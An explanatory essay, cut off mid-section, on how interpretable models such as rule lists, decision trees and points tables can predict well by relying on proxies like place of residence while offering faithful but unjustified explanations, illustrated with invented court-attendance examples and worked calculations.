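# How an interpretable model can mislead when it relies on proxies for causes

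## What an interpretable model tells its reader

An interpretable model is a predictive model whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. Courts, hospitals and lenders use such models to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again, fall ill or default on a loan. Usually a computer program builds the model from past records, searching for the variables that best predict the outcome while keeping the model short. Anyone can check how the model calculates a given prediction, but reading the model does not show whether its variables have anything to do with what causes the outcome.

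An invented example shows the gap. A city court wants to know which defendants will miss their next hearing, and a program returns this list:

1. If the defendant lives in an outer district, predict a missed hearing.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant missed a hearing in the past two years, predict a missed hearing.
3. Otherwise, predict that the defendant will attend.

Suppose people in this city miss hearings mostly because of on-call work. On-call workers learn their hours the evening before, so they cannot promise to be free on a given morning, and they may lose their jobs if they refuse a shift. Many of them live in the outer districts because on-call work pays badly and rents are lower there. The courthouse is equally easy to reach from everywhere in the city. The court's records include every defendant's address but nothing about working hours.

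The first line will then predict well, even though living in an outer district does not cause anyone to miss court. An on-call worker who moved to the centre and kept the same job would miss just as many hearings, and an office worker who moved to an outer district would still turn up.

### Reading a rule list, a tree and a points table

The court's model is a rule list, an ordered list of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits the case gives the prediction. The third line has no condition of its own, but because of the order it applies only to people who live centrally and have no recent absence. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that a reader cannot consider any rule in such a list independently of the rules before it.

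A decision tree is a sequence of questions about a case, each answer leading to the next question or to a prediction. Drawn as a tree, the court's model starts with the district and, for people in the centre, goes on to past absences. The path to a prediction can include conditions that make no difference to it, so a reader who takes the whole path as the reason can be misled. For example, the model predicts that a defendant from the centre with a recent absence will miss court, but the district is irrelevant here because a defendant from an outer district would get the same prediction. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) documents such redundant conditions in trees. It also documents the opposite fault in rule lists, where the conditions of the rule that fires may not be enough to guarantee the prediction unless the reader adds that earlier rules did not fire. It concludes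 that trees need explaining and should not themselves serve as explanations, which seems too strong for a three-line model, though even that takes some care to read.

A points table, or scoring system, gives whole-number points for each characteristic and compares the sum with a cut-off. A table that gives two points for an outer district and two for a recent absence, and predicts a miss at two points or more, would reproduce the court's list exactly. Such tables are older than machine learning. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces them back at least to a parole model of 1928, which gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone could follow the sum, but it didn't explain why a recent immigrant would be more likely to break parole.

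The forms overlap a good deal. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that every rule list is a one-sided tree and that any tree can be rewritten as a rule list. Any of them can also grow too large to read. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of two classes whose true dividing line is y = x. A tree can only approximate that line with many small if-then steps, and a person learns as little from those steps as from a neural network's weights.

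A black box is a model that is too complicated for a person to follow or that its owner keeps secret. To explain a black box, developers often build a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. Rudin argues that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, while one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%. An imitation can also match nearly every output and still use different variables. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary American tool for predicting re-arrest, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. No such dispute can arise about the court's three lines, because they are both the calculation and its explanation.

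### Three questions in one "why"

Suppose a defendant from an outer district asks why the court has imposed stricter conditions on her. She may be asking any of these:

- Why did the model give this output?
- Why is a missed hearing likely in my case?
- Is that reason a fair ground for treating me this way?

The list fully explains the model's output, which is based on her living in an outer district, but it does not explain why a missed hearing is likely. Many of her neighbours are likely to miss hearings because they work on call, but the list does not include on-call work, and she may not work on call herself. She also cannot learn from the list whether a court should hold her address against her.

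A *cause* is a factor that, if changed, would change the outcome or its probability. On-call work is a cause in the example, because a defendant who got regular hours would be more likely to attend. An *intervention* is an action that changes such a factor, as opposed to observing its value. A *proxy* is a variable that helps predict the outcome because it is associated with a cause, not because changing it would change the outcome. The outer district is a proxy of a kind called a *location indicator*, a variable that records where a person lives or is. On-call work is also a *confounder*, because it influences both the district, through pay and rent, and the outcome, which makes the two correlated. The second line of the list is probably a proxy too, since the same working hours may have caused both the old absence and the new one.

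A *faithful explanation* accurately describes how the model computed its output. A *justified explanation* also gives a true reason why the outcome is likely in the world. "The model predicted a missed hearing because you live in an outer district" is faithful but not justified. If the court recorded working hours and put them in the first line of the list, "because you work on call" could be both. If an on-call worker were given that explanation under the existing list, it would be true about the world but false about the model, which has no information on anyone's shifts.

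In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas make a similar distinction between inscrutable models, which are too complex to follow, and nonintuitive models, which people can follow but which rest on relationships they cannot make sense of. Describing a model's rules solves the first problem, but it doesn't explain why the rules are what they are or show that they are a defensible basis for a decision. In their account, people usually judge whether the rules are defensible by intuition, without noticing that they are doing so. This is easy to do with the outer-district rule, because stories about people in outer districts come readily to mind. Selbst and Barocas also warn against expecting causes to remove the difficulty, since real causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation.

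Discussions of fairness use "justification" slightly differently from the definition above. Lawyers often use the word for the reasons that make a decision acceptable, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026) contrasts justification in this sense with an explanation of how the decision came about. An explanation is justified in the sense defined here if the stated reason is true of the world. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes epistemic justification, which rests on the model's overall track record, from moral justification, which concerns matters such as fairness and legitimacy. A good record of predictions would justify the court's list epistemically but leave open whether it is morally justified. Similarly, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), the European Data Protection Board has endorsed guidelines under which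 a justification covers why the categories of data are pertinent and why the profile is relevant to the decision, neither of which appears in a printout of the list's three lines.

Finding the cause also doesn't settle what is fair. In the example, on-call work causes missed hearings, but many people would still object to locking someone up for having an insecure job. Many would accept a past absence as a reason to detain someone, even though it is probably a proxy, because it is at least something the defendant did.

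### Rudin's case and Lipton's warning

Rudin's argument about high-stakes decisions, such as those on bail or medical treatment, rests on the accuracy of readable models as well as the unreliability of attached explanations. Rudin rejects many developers' assumption that a readable model must predict less well, calling it a myth for structured data with meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. In criminal justice, a program called CORELS produced a list of three rules that use only age, sex and the number of past offences. The list predicts re-arrest in Florida data about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

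Rudin explains this by the *Rashomon set*, all the models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) links the set's size to noise. When people with identical records go on to have different outcomes, many models predict about equally well. Missed hearings and re-arrests are surely noisy in this sense, whereas recognising objects in photographs is not, and complex neural networks dominate there.

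Short models also have practical advantages. They need fewer inputs, which leaves fewer chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item forms will contain at least one error. A judge can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

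Rudin states explicitly that models of re-offending are purely predictive, so a variable's importance in the model does not reflect a causal relationship with the outcome. The 2025 paper goes further and states that past crimes do not cause future ones. That may be too strong, since a criminal record can lead to someone losing a job, which may contribute to re-offending, but the case for readable models does not depend on it.

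Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, notes that training rewards a model for finding associations, and that an unobserved cause may always be responsible for both of the associated variables. Even the direction of an association can depend on which other variables the developer included. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also contains indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Some associations do reflect causes, as with smoking and lung cancer, but the model doesn't show which ones. Lipton hopes only that scientists can use readable models to form hypotheses, which they would then test by experiment.

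The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. Rudin holds that people should be able to see what a model computes, and Lipton warns that seeing it does not reveal how the world works. If anything, Lipton's warning is a reason to want the readable model. Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models do not create trust but let people decide whether to trust. A judge who reads "lives in an outer district" can ask what the district has to do with attendance, which a judge who sees only "high risk" would not know to ask. Rudin and Lipton disagree about the trade-off between transparency and predictive power. Lipton cautions against giving up predictive power for transparency, and Rudin thinks that with data of this kind, transparency seldom requires it.

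In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) borrow a division of statistical aims into describing patterns, predicting new cases and explaining cause and effect. They argue that an account of how a prediction model works is a description. They tested this idea on simulated patients, for whom they had set the causes themselves. Diabetes led both to kidney disease and to insulin prescriptions, but the model received data on insulin and not on diabetes. It predicted kidney disease well, and insulin was the strongest predictor. Stopping the insulin would not have prevented any kidney disease and would probably have harmed the patients. Their model was a black box with an explanation attached, but Carriero and colleagues hold that the conclusion applies equally to models that are transparent by design. That seems right, since the problem came from the missing data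 on diabetes and not from the form of the model.

Researchers still use "interpretable" in different ways. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) agree that attached explanations by default concern "the model, not the world". But in their glossary they reserve "interpretable" for models whose variables and mechanisms also fit the scientific knowledge of the field. The court's list plainly counts as interpretable by Rudin's standard but might not by theirs.

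Zapata Gonzalez (2026) argues in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* that no degree of transparency implies causal understanding, so the causal knowledge has to come from somewhere else. The proposed method starts from a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, then fits a readable model to each variable using only its direct causes. Such a model can estimate what would happen under an intervention, provided the diagram is right. People draw the diagram from expert knowledge, from algorithms that rely on their own assumptions, or from both, and Zapata Gonzalez concedes that in practice nobody can confirm that it is exactly correct. In the court's case, someone would first have to think of including working hours and then collect the data.

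## How a tree or rule list comes to use a proxy

A model can use a proxy even when data on the cause has been collected. A tree-building program compares variables only by how well they sort past records, so if a court records addresses accurately but the cause carelessly, the program may well choose the address.

A second invented city shows this with numbers. Its courthouse stands beside a motorway, equally far from every district, and people miss hearings because they have no transport, meaning a car or a dependable lift. Working hours have no effect. The court has records of 1,000 defendants with one hearing each, half from the outer district and half from the inner. In the outer district 80% lack transport, compared with 20% in the inner district, because people who cannot afford a car tend to live where rents are low. Defendants without transport miss 40% of their hearings, and the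 others miss 10%. The district itself has no further effect, so moving someone to the inner district without giving them transport would not change their chance of missing a hearing.

### How the program picks a question

The classic tree-building program is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which the statistician Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. It starts with all the records in one group and considers every question that would divide the group in two. A yes/no variable supplies one question, such as "Does the defendant live in the outer district?" A numerical variable such as distance supplies one for every possible cut-off. The program scores each question, splits the group using the best one, and repeats the process in each new group. It stops when the groups get too small or further splits would improve the score too little, and it usually prunes some branches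 afterwards.

A question's usual score is the drop it produces in *Gini impurity*, which measures how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group missed their hearing, the impurity is 2p(1−p). This is the chance that two records drawn at random from the group, putting the first back before drawing the second, have different outcomes. It is 0 if everyone in the group had the same outcome and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if half of them missed. The drop is the impurity of the whole group minus the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their size.

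In the court's records, 250 of the 1,000 defendants missed their hearing, so the starting impurity is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. If the court knew exactly who had transport, it could split the defendants into 500 without it, 40% of whom missed their hearing, and 500 with it, 10% of whom did. Those groups have impurities of 0.48 and 0.18, which average 0.33, so the split would reduce impurity by 0.045.

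When the two groups are the same size, the overall share p is the average of their shares, p₁ and p₂, and the formula for the drop simplifies to (p₁−p₂)²/2. The drop then depends only on the gap between the two shares. For transport the gap is 0.3, so the drop is 0.3²/2 = 0.045, as before.

For district, the 500 outer residents account for 170 missed hearings (34%), 160 by the 400 people without transport and 10 by the 100 with it. The 500 inner residents account for 80 (16%). The gap is 0.18 and the drop is 0.0162. With accurate transport data, the program would therefore use transport first. It would not use district after that, because people with the same transport miss hearings at the same rate in both districts.

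### A badly recorded cause

The court knows about defendants' transport only from a questionnaire they fill in weeks before the hearing. Some report a car that later breaks down, and others find a lift after handing in the form. Suppose the answer is wrong for 30% of defendants, regardless of where they live or whether they have transport. Then 500 people report having no transport, but only 350 of them lack it. The group reporting no transport misses 31% of hearings, and the group reporting transport misses 19%.

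| First question | Missed if yes | Missed if no | Drop in impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks transport (true value, unknown to the court) | 40% | 10% | 0.045 |
| Lives in the outer district | 34% | 16% | 0.0162 |
| Reports having no transport | 31% | 19% | 0.0072 |

The program picks the district, whose score is more than twice the questionnaire's. Gathering more records of the same kind would not help, because the gaps of 18 and 12 points are not caused by chance in a small sample. With a million records, the program would choose the district even more consistently.

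If the questionnaire is wrong for a share e of defendants, the gap between its two groups is 0.3 × (1−2e). When e exceeds 0.2, this gap falls below the district's 0.18, and the program uses the district instead. The threshold is 20% because the district is also an imperfect measure of transport. Assuming that outer residents lack transport and inner residents have it would be wrong for 20% of the people in each district. The program chooses whichever of the two measures has fewer errors.

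Real courts need correct addresses to send notices, but they have no similar reason to record who has a working car. The same is probably true of many public bodies and lenders, so a tree or rule list built from their records would be more likely to use location indicators than the circumstances they stand in for.

The resulting tree gives every outer resident a 34% chance of missing the hearing and every inner resident a 16% chance. These are correct averages for the districts, but nobody's own chance is 34% or 16%. The tree is furthest out for 200 people:

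- 100 outer residents have transport. The tree puts their chance at 34%, and it is really 10%.
- 100 inner residents have no transport. The tree puts their chance at 16%, and it is really 40%.

For the other 800, the prediction is off by six points. If an outer resident with a reliable car asks why her score is high, she will be told it is because of where she lives. That explanation accurately describes how the model scored her, but it doesn't justify the score.

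Using both variables, so that the model compares people with the same answer on the form, does little to correct the error. Among defendants who report having no transport, outer residents missed 37.1% of hearings (115 of 310) and inner residents missed 21.1% (40 of 190). Among those who report having transport, the figures are 28.9% and 12.9%. The district still seems to make a difference of 16 percentage points, compared with 18 before, although its true effect is zero.

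The false effect remains because people who give the same answer do not all have the same access to transport. Of the 310 outer residents who report having none, 280 actually have none. Of the 190 inner residents who give that answer, only 70 have none, and the other 120 made a mistake. The address therefore still contains information about transport that the form does not record. Someone reading the tree could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the court had taken transport into account and that something else must be wrong with people in the outer district.

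All this assumes that errors on the form are random. If people who are likely to miss court are also more likely to overstate their access to transport, the questionnaire will perform even worse. The calculation also changes if outer residents fill in the form more carefully than inner residents. The court could find out whether either is true only by checking some of the answers.

### Programs that trade errors against length

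CART never goes back to see whether a different first question would have led to a better tree. Rudin points out that it does not optimise any overall objective and relies on rules of thumb for splitting and pruning. Newer programs score whole models instead. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, use this objective, where lower is better:

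share of records misclassified + λ × number of leaves

A leaf is an end point of the tree, where it makes a prediction, and λ is the penalty the developer chooses for each leaf. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 records, each extra leaf adds the same penalty as ten errors, so a question is worth adding only if it prevents more than ten errors. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), the program that produced the re-arrest list Rudin compares with COMPAS, similarly penalizes each rule in a list.

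There are too many possible models to score one by one, so these programs rule out many at once. They take an unfinished tree and calculate the best score it could reach if all its unfinished branches classified everyone correctly. If that score is worse than the score of the best complete tree found so far, they discard the unfinished tree and every tree that would extend it. At the end, they can prove that no better model exists among those they were allowed to consider.

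Applied to the court's records, this objective produces no questions. No group in the data misses more than half its hearings, so predicting that everyone will attend makes the fewest errors, 250. Even perfect data on transport would not reduce that number. Xin and colleagues show a similar case, in which the best tree by plain error count was a single leaf that gave everyone the same prediction.

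A court that wants warnings has to give more weight to missed hearings that the model fails to predict than to false alarms. It might count each unpredicted missed hearing as three errors and each false alarm as one, which gives the 250 missed hearings the same total weight as the 750 attended ones. Predicting attendance for everyone then produces 750 weighted errors. A rule that flags people who report having no transport produces 630, from 345 false alarms and 95 unpredicted missed hearings. A rule that flags outer residents produces 570, from 330 false alarms and 80 unpredicted missed hearings.

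So the optimal program also chooses the district, and unlike CART, it leaves out the questionnaire altogether. Adding the rule "otherwise, if the defendant reports having no transport, predict a missed hearing" would catch 40 more missed hearings, which count as 120 errors, but it would add 150 false alarms. The longer list would therefore be worse even without a penalty for length. The proof of optimality is sound, but it shows only that no other list does better on errors and length combined.

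Neither the drop in impurity nor this objective includes a term for causes. Both would have the same value if living in the outer district really did make people miss court. A developer who wants the program to take causes into account has to arrange that separately, for instance by leaving the district out of the candidate variables.

### Unrecorded causes and variables with many values

An unrecorded cause is the extreme case of a badly recorded one. When a questionnaire about transport is wrong half the time (e = 0.5), its gap of 0.3 × (1−2e) is zero, and it provides no more information than having no questionnaire. The court in the first city had no record of on-call work.

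Missing causes can also make a model more complicated. In *Decision trees compensate for model misspecification*, Panton, Leech and Aitchison (2023) simulated an outcome that depended on six factors, gave a tree-based program only three of them, and varied how many questions deep each tree could be. The six factors did not interact, so trees one question deep should have been enough, but allowing a depth of three reduced the average error from 7.41 to 7.04. This suggests that some branches in a tree may be making up for a variable that nobody collected, and that adding the variable could make the tree shorter. However, each model in the study was a sum of 100 or more trees, so the result may not carry over to a single short tree.

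A tree can also come to use a proxy because the variable has many values, which give the program more questions to try. Even a useless question produces some drop in impurity, because two randomly chosen groups will rarely miss exactly the same share of hearings. In a group of n people, the average drop from a useless yes/no question is about 2p(1−p)/n. For all 1,000 defendants that is below 0.0004, which hardly matters, but as the tree keeps dividing, the groups get smaller, and in a branch of 50 people the average drop is 0.0075. If the program can try twenty unrelated useless questions in that branch, the best of them will typically produce a drop of around 0.034, twice the drop from the district question on the full data.

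A tree can split a yes/no variable in only one way, but a variable with many values offers many possible splits and so has more chances to be chosen. There are 524,287 ways to sort twenty postcodes into two groups, and CART can choose any of them. Numerical variables have a similar advantage. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, tested their program on a credit dataset with 174,581 possible cut-offs across its variables. This advantage favours location indicators such as postcodes and distances over a cause recorded as yes or no, such as whether someone has a car.

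Developers can limit this by penalizing each leaf, refusing to divide small groups, or allowing only a few cut-offs per variable. They can also test the tree on new records, where a chance pattern should disappear. None of these methods would remove the district from the court's tree, because the link between district and missed hearings is real and will show up in new records too.

### Why short models favour proxies

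A tree or rule list can select a proxy over the causes even if the court records every cause perfectly. Suppose missed hearings have three causes: lack of transport, on-call work and lack of childcare. Each affects 80% of outer residents and 20% of inner residents, independently of the others within each district. People with none of these problems miss 10% of hearings, and each problem adds 10 percentage points, up to 40% for people with all three.

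Outer residents again miss 34% of hearings on average and inner residents 16%, so the district scores 0.0162. A question about transport separates people who miss 33.6% from people who miss 16.4%, which scores 0.0148, and questions about the other two causes score the same. The program therefore uses the district for its first question, even though it has accurate data on every cause. The district scores higher because it is linked to all three causes, while any single cause is less strongly linked to the other two.

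A tree that split on all three causes would achieve a larger total drop, 0.0258, but it would need eight leaves to distinguish every combination. A single split on the district achieves 63% of that drop with two leaves. Whether the larger tree is worth using depends on the penalty, and a developer who wants a model that fits on an index card will set the penalty high. If there were only two causes, each adding 15 points, a recorded cause would have been a better split than the district (a gap of 20.4 points against 18), so the problem grows with the number of causes that one variable can stand in for.

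Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove a more general result about simple models. They imagine an institution, such as a college, that admits the applicants with the highest scores. Each applicant has yes/no features and belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. True merit depends only on the features, but the features that go with high merit are less common in the disadvantaged group. A simple model sorts applicants into cells, as a tree does. Each cell is defined by the values of some features and ignores the rest, and everyone in it gets the cell's average merit as their score.

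Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays to simplify its ranking. If disadvantaged applicants write fewer strong essays because they went to poorer schools, their background now helps predict the quality of the unread essays. The college had no reason to consider background when it read the essays, but using it now makes the ranking more accurate and counts against everyone in the group, including those who write well. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that whenever a simplified model of this kind ignores group membership and averages over people who really differ, adding group membership increases accuracy and reduces the disadvantaged group's share of the places.

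The court example has the same structure, with outer residents as the disadvantaged group. If the court ignores transport and treats everyone alike, it predicts a 25% chance that each defendant will miss the hearing. Adding the district improves the predictions but disadvantages outer residents.

Their other main result is that for every such simple model, some more complex model is at least as accurate and equitable at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. Suppose the court can release 500 people without conditions. If it chooses by district, it releases only inner residents, who miss 16% of their hearings. If it could choose by actual transport, the people released would miss 10%, and 100 of them would come from the outer district.

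This result is compatible with Rudin's finding that simple models predict about as well as complex ones on noisy data, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a better model exists, not that it is much better. They also assume that the true merit of every kind of applicant is known. A developer with a few thousand noisy records may be unable to find the better model, and a more complex model can't recover information about transport that nobody recorded properly. Their definition of simplicity is also narrower than interpretability, as they acknowledge. The proof still undermines the idea that simplifying a model doesn't harm fairness as long as accuracy stays about the same.

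### Many good trees, and a different reason from each

Each program so far has returned a single best model, but Breiman pointed out in 2001 that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same error rate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin recounts that Breiman used it against statisticians who inferred causes from a model that fitted well. Two statisticians could fit different models to the same data, find that both passed the usual tests, and reach different conclusions about how nature works. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied with a practical example in which all the models with 27 to 36 variables had performed equally well on test data.

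The court can produce a Rashomon set of its own by improving the questionnaire until it is wrong exactly 20% of the time. People who report having no transport now miss 34% of hearings and the others 16%, the same figures as for the two districts. A tree that asks only about the district and a tree that asks only about reported transport are then equally accurate by any measure. If the court flags everyone above 25%, they treat the 1,000 defendants as follows:

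- 340 outer residents report having no transport, and both trees flag them. One tree's reason is the address and the other's is the lack of transport. The second reason is true of 320 of these people.
- 340 inner residents report having transport, and neither tree flags them.
- The trees disagree about the remaining 320. The district tree flags the 160 outer residents who report having transport, and the questionnaire tree flags the 160 inner residents who report having none.

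The court cannot decide which tree to use from the accuracy figures, yet the choice determines the outcome for almost a third of defendants and the reason given to the rest.

CART itself uses such substitutes. For each question in the tree, it can store *surrogate splits*, backup questions that divide people in nearly the same way, to use when someone's answer to the main question is missing. If the court had a tree based on true transport, the district would be a good surrogate, because it puts 80% of defendants on the same side. In effect, the surrogates are variables that could have replaced the one in the tree with little loss of accuracy, and a cause and its proxy will often appear together among them.

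Until recently nobody could list all the good trees for a real dataset. With only ten yes/no variables and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. In 2022, Xin and colleagues did this for short trees by changing the search program to discard an unfinished tree only when it could no longer come within a chosen margin of the best score. For COMPAS, a dataset of re-arrests in Florida, about 10¹² trees scored within 15% of the best one when the penalty for length was low. For a small benchmark called Monk2, the program found about 10⁸ trees in 46 seconds, while a standard method of sampling trees at random found 488 different ones in the same time.

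The number of trees in a Rashomon set depends heavily on the margin and the penalty, and even a large set is a tiny fraction of all possible trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of around 10⁻³⁷ percent. The paper's program, PRAXIS, finds nearly all the trees in the set much faster than earlier methods. On data about customers leaving a company, it took 35 seconds, while an exact method took more than 34 hours.

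Many of the trees in these sets also make identical predictions despite having different structures. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) found that a Rashomon set of about 12,800 trees for the COMPAS data contained only about 2,100 that differed in their predictions. For example, a tree that predicts "yes" only if two conditions both hold can test either condition first without changing any prediction.

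The order of the splits can still change how important each variable appears. With the original questionnaire, which is wrong 30% of the time, the court could build a tree that splits on district first and then on reported transport, or the reverse. Both trees sort people into the same four groups and make the same predictions. A common measure of a variable's importance adds up the drops in impurity from its splits. District gets 84% of the total drop if it comes first and 63% if it comes second, so a report on the model could call reported transport a minor factor or a substantial one.

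The single best tree often identifies the same most important variables as a larger set of good trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) measured a variable's importance by how much the trees' scores worsened without it. The five most important variables according to the single best tree largely matched those according to the best 10,000 trees on 19 of 29 datasets. Using the best 100 trees instead of the single best raised this to 26. Complete rankings of all the variables were much less stable, and the single best tree's ranking agreed well with that of the best 10,000 on only 5 datasets.

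Xin and colleagues calculated the range of each variable's importance across the Rashomon set by swapping the variable's values between people and measuring how much the errors increased. In a survey about coupons for bars, the most important variable in every good tree was how often people already went to bars. In the COMPAS data, variables counting past offences were very important to some good trees, but the others may not have needed them.

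These studies make it less likely that a variable's importance is an accident of one tree, but they cannot distinguish causes from proxies. With the original questionnaire, the district would rank above reported transport in practically every good tree the court could build, because it predicts better. A proxy linked to several causes may well have the most stable importance of any variable.

The numbers also depend on how finely the developer divides numerical variables. Most of these programs work only with yes/no questions, so developers usually reduce a variable such as distance to a handful of cut-offs. In the ArborEnum experiments, Heile and colleagues added cut-offs step by step and counted the people who received conflicting predictions from different good trees. With a coarse set of cut-offs, they missed some of these conflicts and some important variables. A court that checked only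 a few distances could wrongly conclude that its good trees all make the same prediction about a defendant.

Most programs still return only one tree. McTavish and colleagues note that when several trees make identical predictions, the choice between them is usually arbitrary. A defendant hears only the reason that happens to be in the tree the court received.

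## The causal links that make a proxy predict

A proxy can be linked to an outcome in several ways. The type of link affects how the proxy misleads the reader and when it stops predicting the outcome. In the diagrams below, arrows run from cause to effect.

### A shared cause

*chemotherapy drugs ← advanced cancer → return to hospital*

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The model is additive, meaning it uses a separate curve for each variable to score how much its value raises or lowers the risk, then adds up the scores. After training on 195,901 patients, it gave one patient a 93% chance of returning. The six terms that contributed most to this prediction were all drugs, mostly for cancer or nausea from chemotherapy. A cancer that was not responding to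 treatment probably led to both the heavy doses of these drugs and further hospital stays.

Someone who read the six terms as causes might stop the anti-nausea drug, but stopping it would not keep anyone out of hospital. The prediction would also go wrong if doctors began giving the same drugs to patients with early cancers.

*staff count ← batch size → energy use*

In a factory simulated by Zapata Gonzalez, batch size affected both the number of workers and the energy used, while the number of workers had no effect on energy. A program that searches for short formulas produced one that predicted energy use from productivity and the number of workers, leaving out batch size. On 8,000 new batches, the formula's errors came to only 0.7% of the energy used.

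Zapata Gonzalez then asked how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units. The formula didn't include batch size, so it gave the same answers as before, and its error rose to 42%. The error of an additive model trained on all the variables rose from 0.2% to 10%. When the same two methods used only the true causes, their errors stayed below 0.5%. The black boxes in the comparison also gave weight to staff count, but a manager could easily act on the short formula's mistake by cutting staff to save power. The formula's ordinary predictions would also fail if the factory automated and made the same batches with fewer people.

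### A distant cause behind a nearer one

*blood transfusion → HIV infection → AIDS*

Before blood banks screened donations for HIV, repeated transfusions increased the risk of AIDS, but only by infecting people with the virus. Kraemer and colleagues (2001), in *How Do Risk Factors Work Together?*, use HIV infection as an example of a *mediator*, a factor through which an earlier one has its effect. Transfusions were a real cause, so they were not strictly a proxy, but a rule that predicted AIDS from past transfusions would still have misled a reader who took it to mean that transfusions were themselves harmful. A patient who already had the virus would not have lowered their risk of AIDS by refusing another transfusion. The rule would also have stopped working once screening made transfusions safe, although the disease had not changed.

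Caruana and colleagues may have found a similar chain in a second model, which predicted deaths from pneumonia. Its curve for age has a small jump at 67. They suggest retirement might explain the jump, since it can change how active people are, what health insurance they have and how soon they see a doctor. In that case, the jump would move if people retired later. They do not rule out that the jump is an accident of the data.

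### A test for proxies, applied to a location

Kraemer and colleagues also offer a test for proxies that does not require anyone to have proved what the causes are. It starts from two *risk factors*, meaning variables that are associated with an outcome and come before it. B is a *proxy risk factor* for A if:

- A and B are correlated;
- A comes before B, or neither comes first;
- A *dominates*, meaning that A alone predicts the outcome better than B alone or the two combined (as "A and B" or "A or B").

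For the court beside the motorway, A is lack of transport, which causes missed hearings, and B is living in the outer district. The two are clearly correlated. Kraemer and colleagues compare predictions using, among other measures, Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement between prediction and outcome after correcting for chance. Kappa is 0.30 when flagging everyone who truly lacks transport, 0.18 when flagging outer residents, 0.27 when flagging people who meet both conditions, and 0.22 when flagging those who meet either. Lack of transport alone predicts best, so it dominates, and living in the outer district is a proxy for it unless the residence came first.

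If people had moved to the outer district before losing their transport, the figures would be the same, but transport would be a mediator and the district a possible distant cause. A court that has current addresses but no dates cannot tell which came first. Kraemer and colleagues warn that even a clear order in time shows only that the data are consistent with a causal chain.

The test also depends on how well the court has recorded the cause. With the questionnaire that is wrong for 30% of defendants, reported lack of transport has a kappa of 0.12. The best rule is now to flag outer residents who also report having no transport, which has a kappa of 0.19, just above that of the district alone. Neither variable dominates, so the test classifies them as *overlapping risk factors*, two measures of the same thing. That description is fair, but Kraemer and colleagues suggest combining such measures,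 which would keep the district in the model without showing the court that the address itself has no effect.

A location can also be a real cause. Someone who lives beside a busy road breathes more exhaust fumes, and someone who lives an hour from the nearest hospital waits longer for treatment after a heart attack. Moving house would change both risks. The same postcode might be a cause in a model of lung disease and a proxy in a model of missed hearings, so nobody can tell which it is from the variable's name alone.

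Socioeconomic status predicts later psychiatric problems in children. Kraemer and colleagues describe how researchers broke it down into parts such as parents' education, harsh discipline and repeated changes of childcare, and each part also predicted the problems. A postcode similarly combines air quality, rents, bus routes and many other things, only some of which may affect the outcome.

### An effect of the outcome

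*fatal decline → very low blood pressure*

Some variables predict an outcome because the outcome has already begun. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) set out to predict from patients' condition on arrival whether they would die in hospital. However, the database contained the most abnormal finding from the first 48 hours. One of their example rules predicts death if systolic blood pressure is below 60. If a patient died on the second day, that reading may have come from the patient's final hours.

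A doctor might mistake the rule for an early warning, but a patient who is going to die may still have normal blood pressure on arrival. The rule would then miss patients it identified correctly in the records. The example is not clear-cut, because very low blood pressure can also cause death, and a single worst reading does not show whether the low pressure or the patient's decline came first. For this reason, Kraemer and colleagues exclude consequences of a disorder from their definition of a risk factor, and they note that studies that measure everything at once often cannot tell the two apart.

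### Traces of earlier decisions

*serious illness → worried doctor → blood test at an unusual hour*

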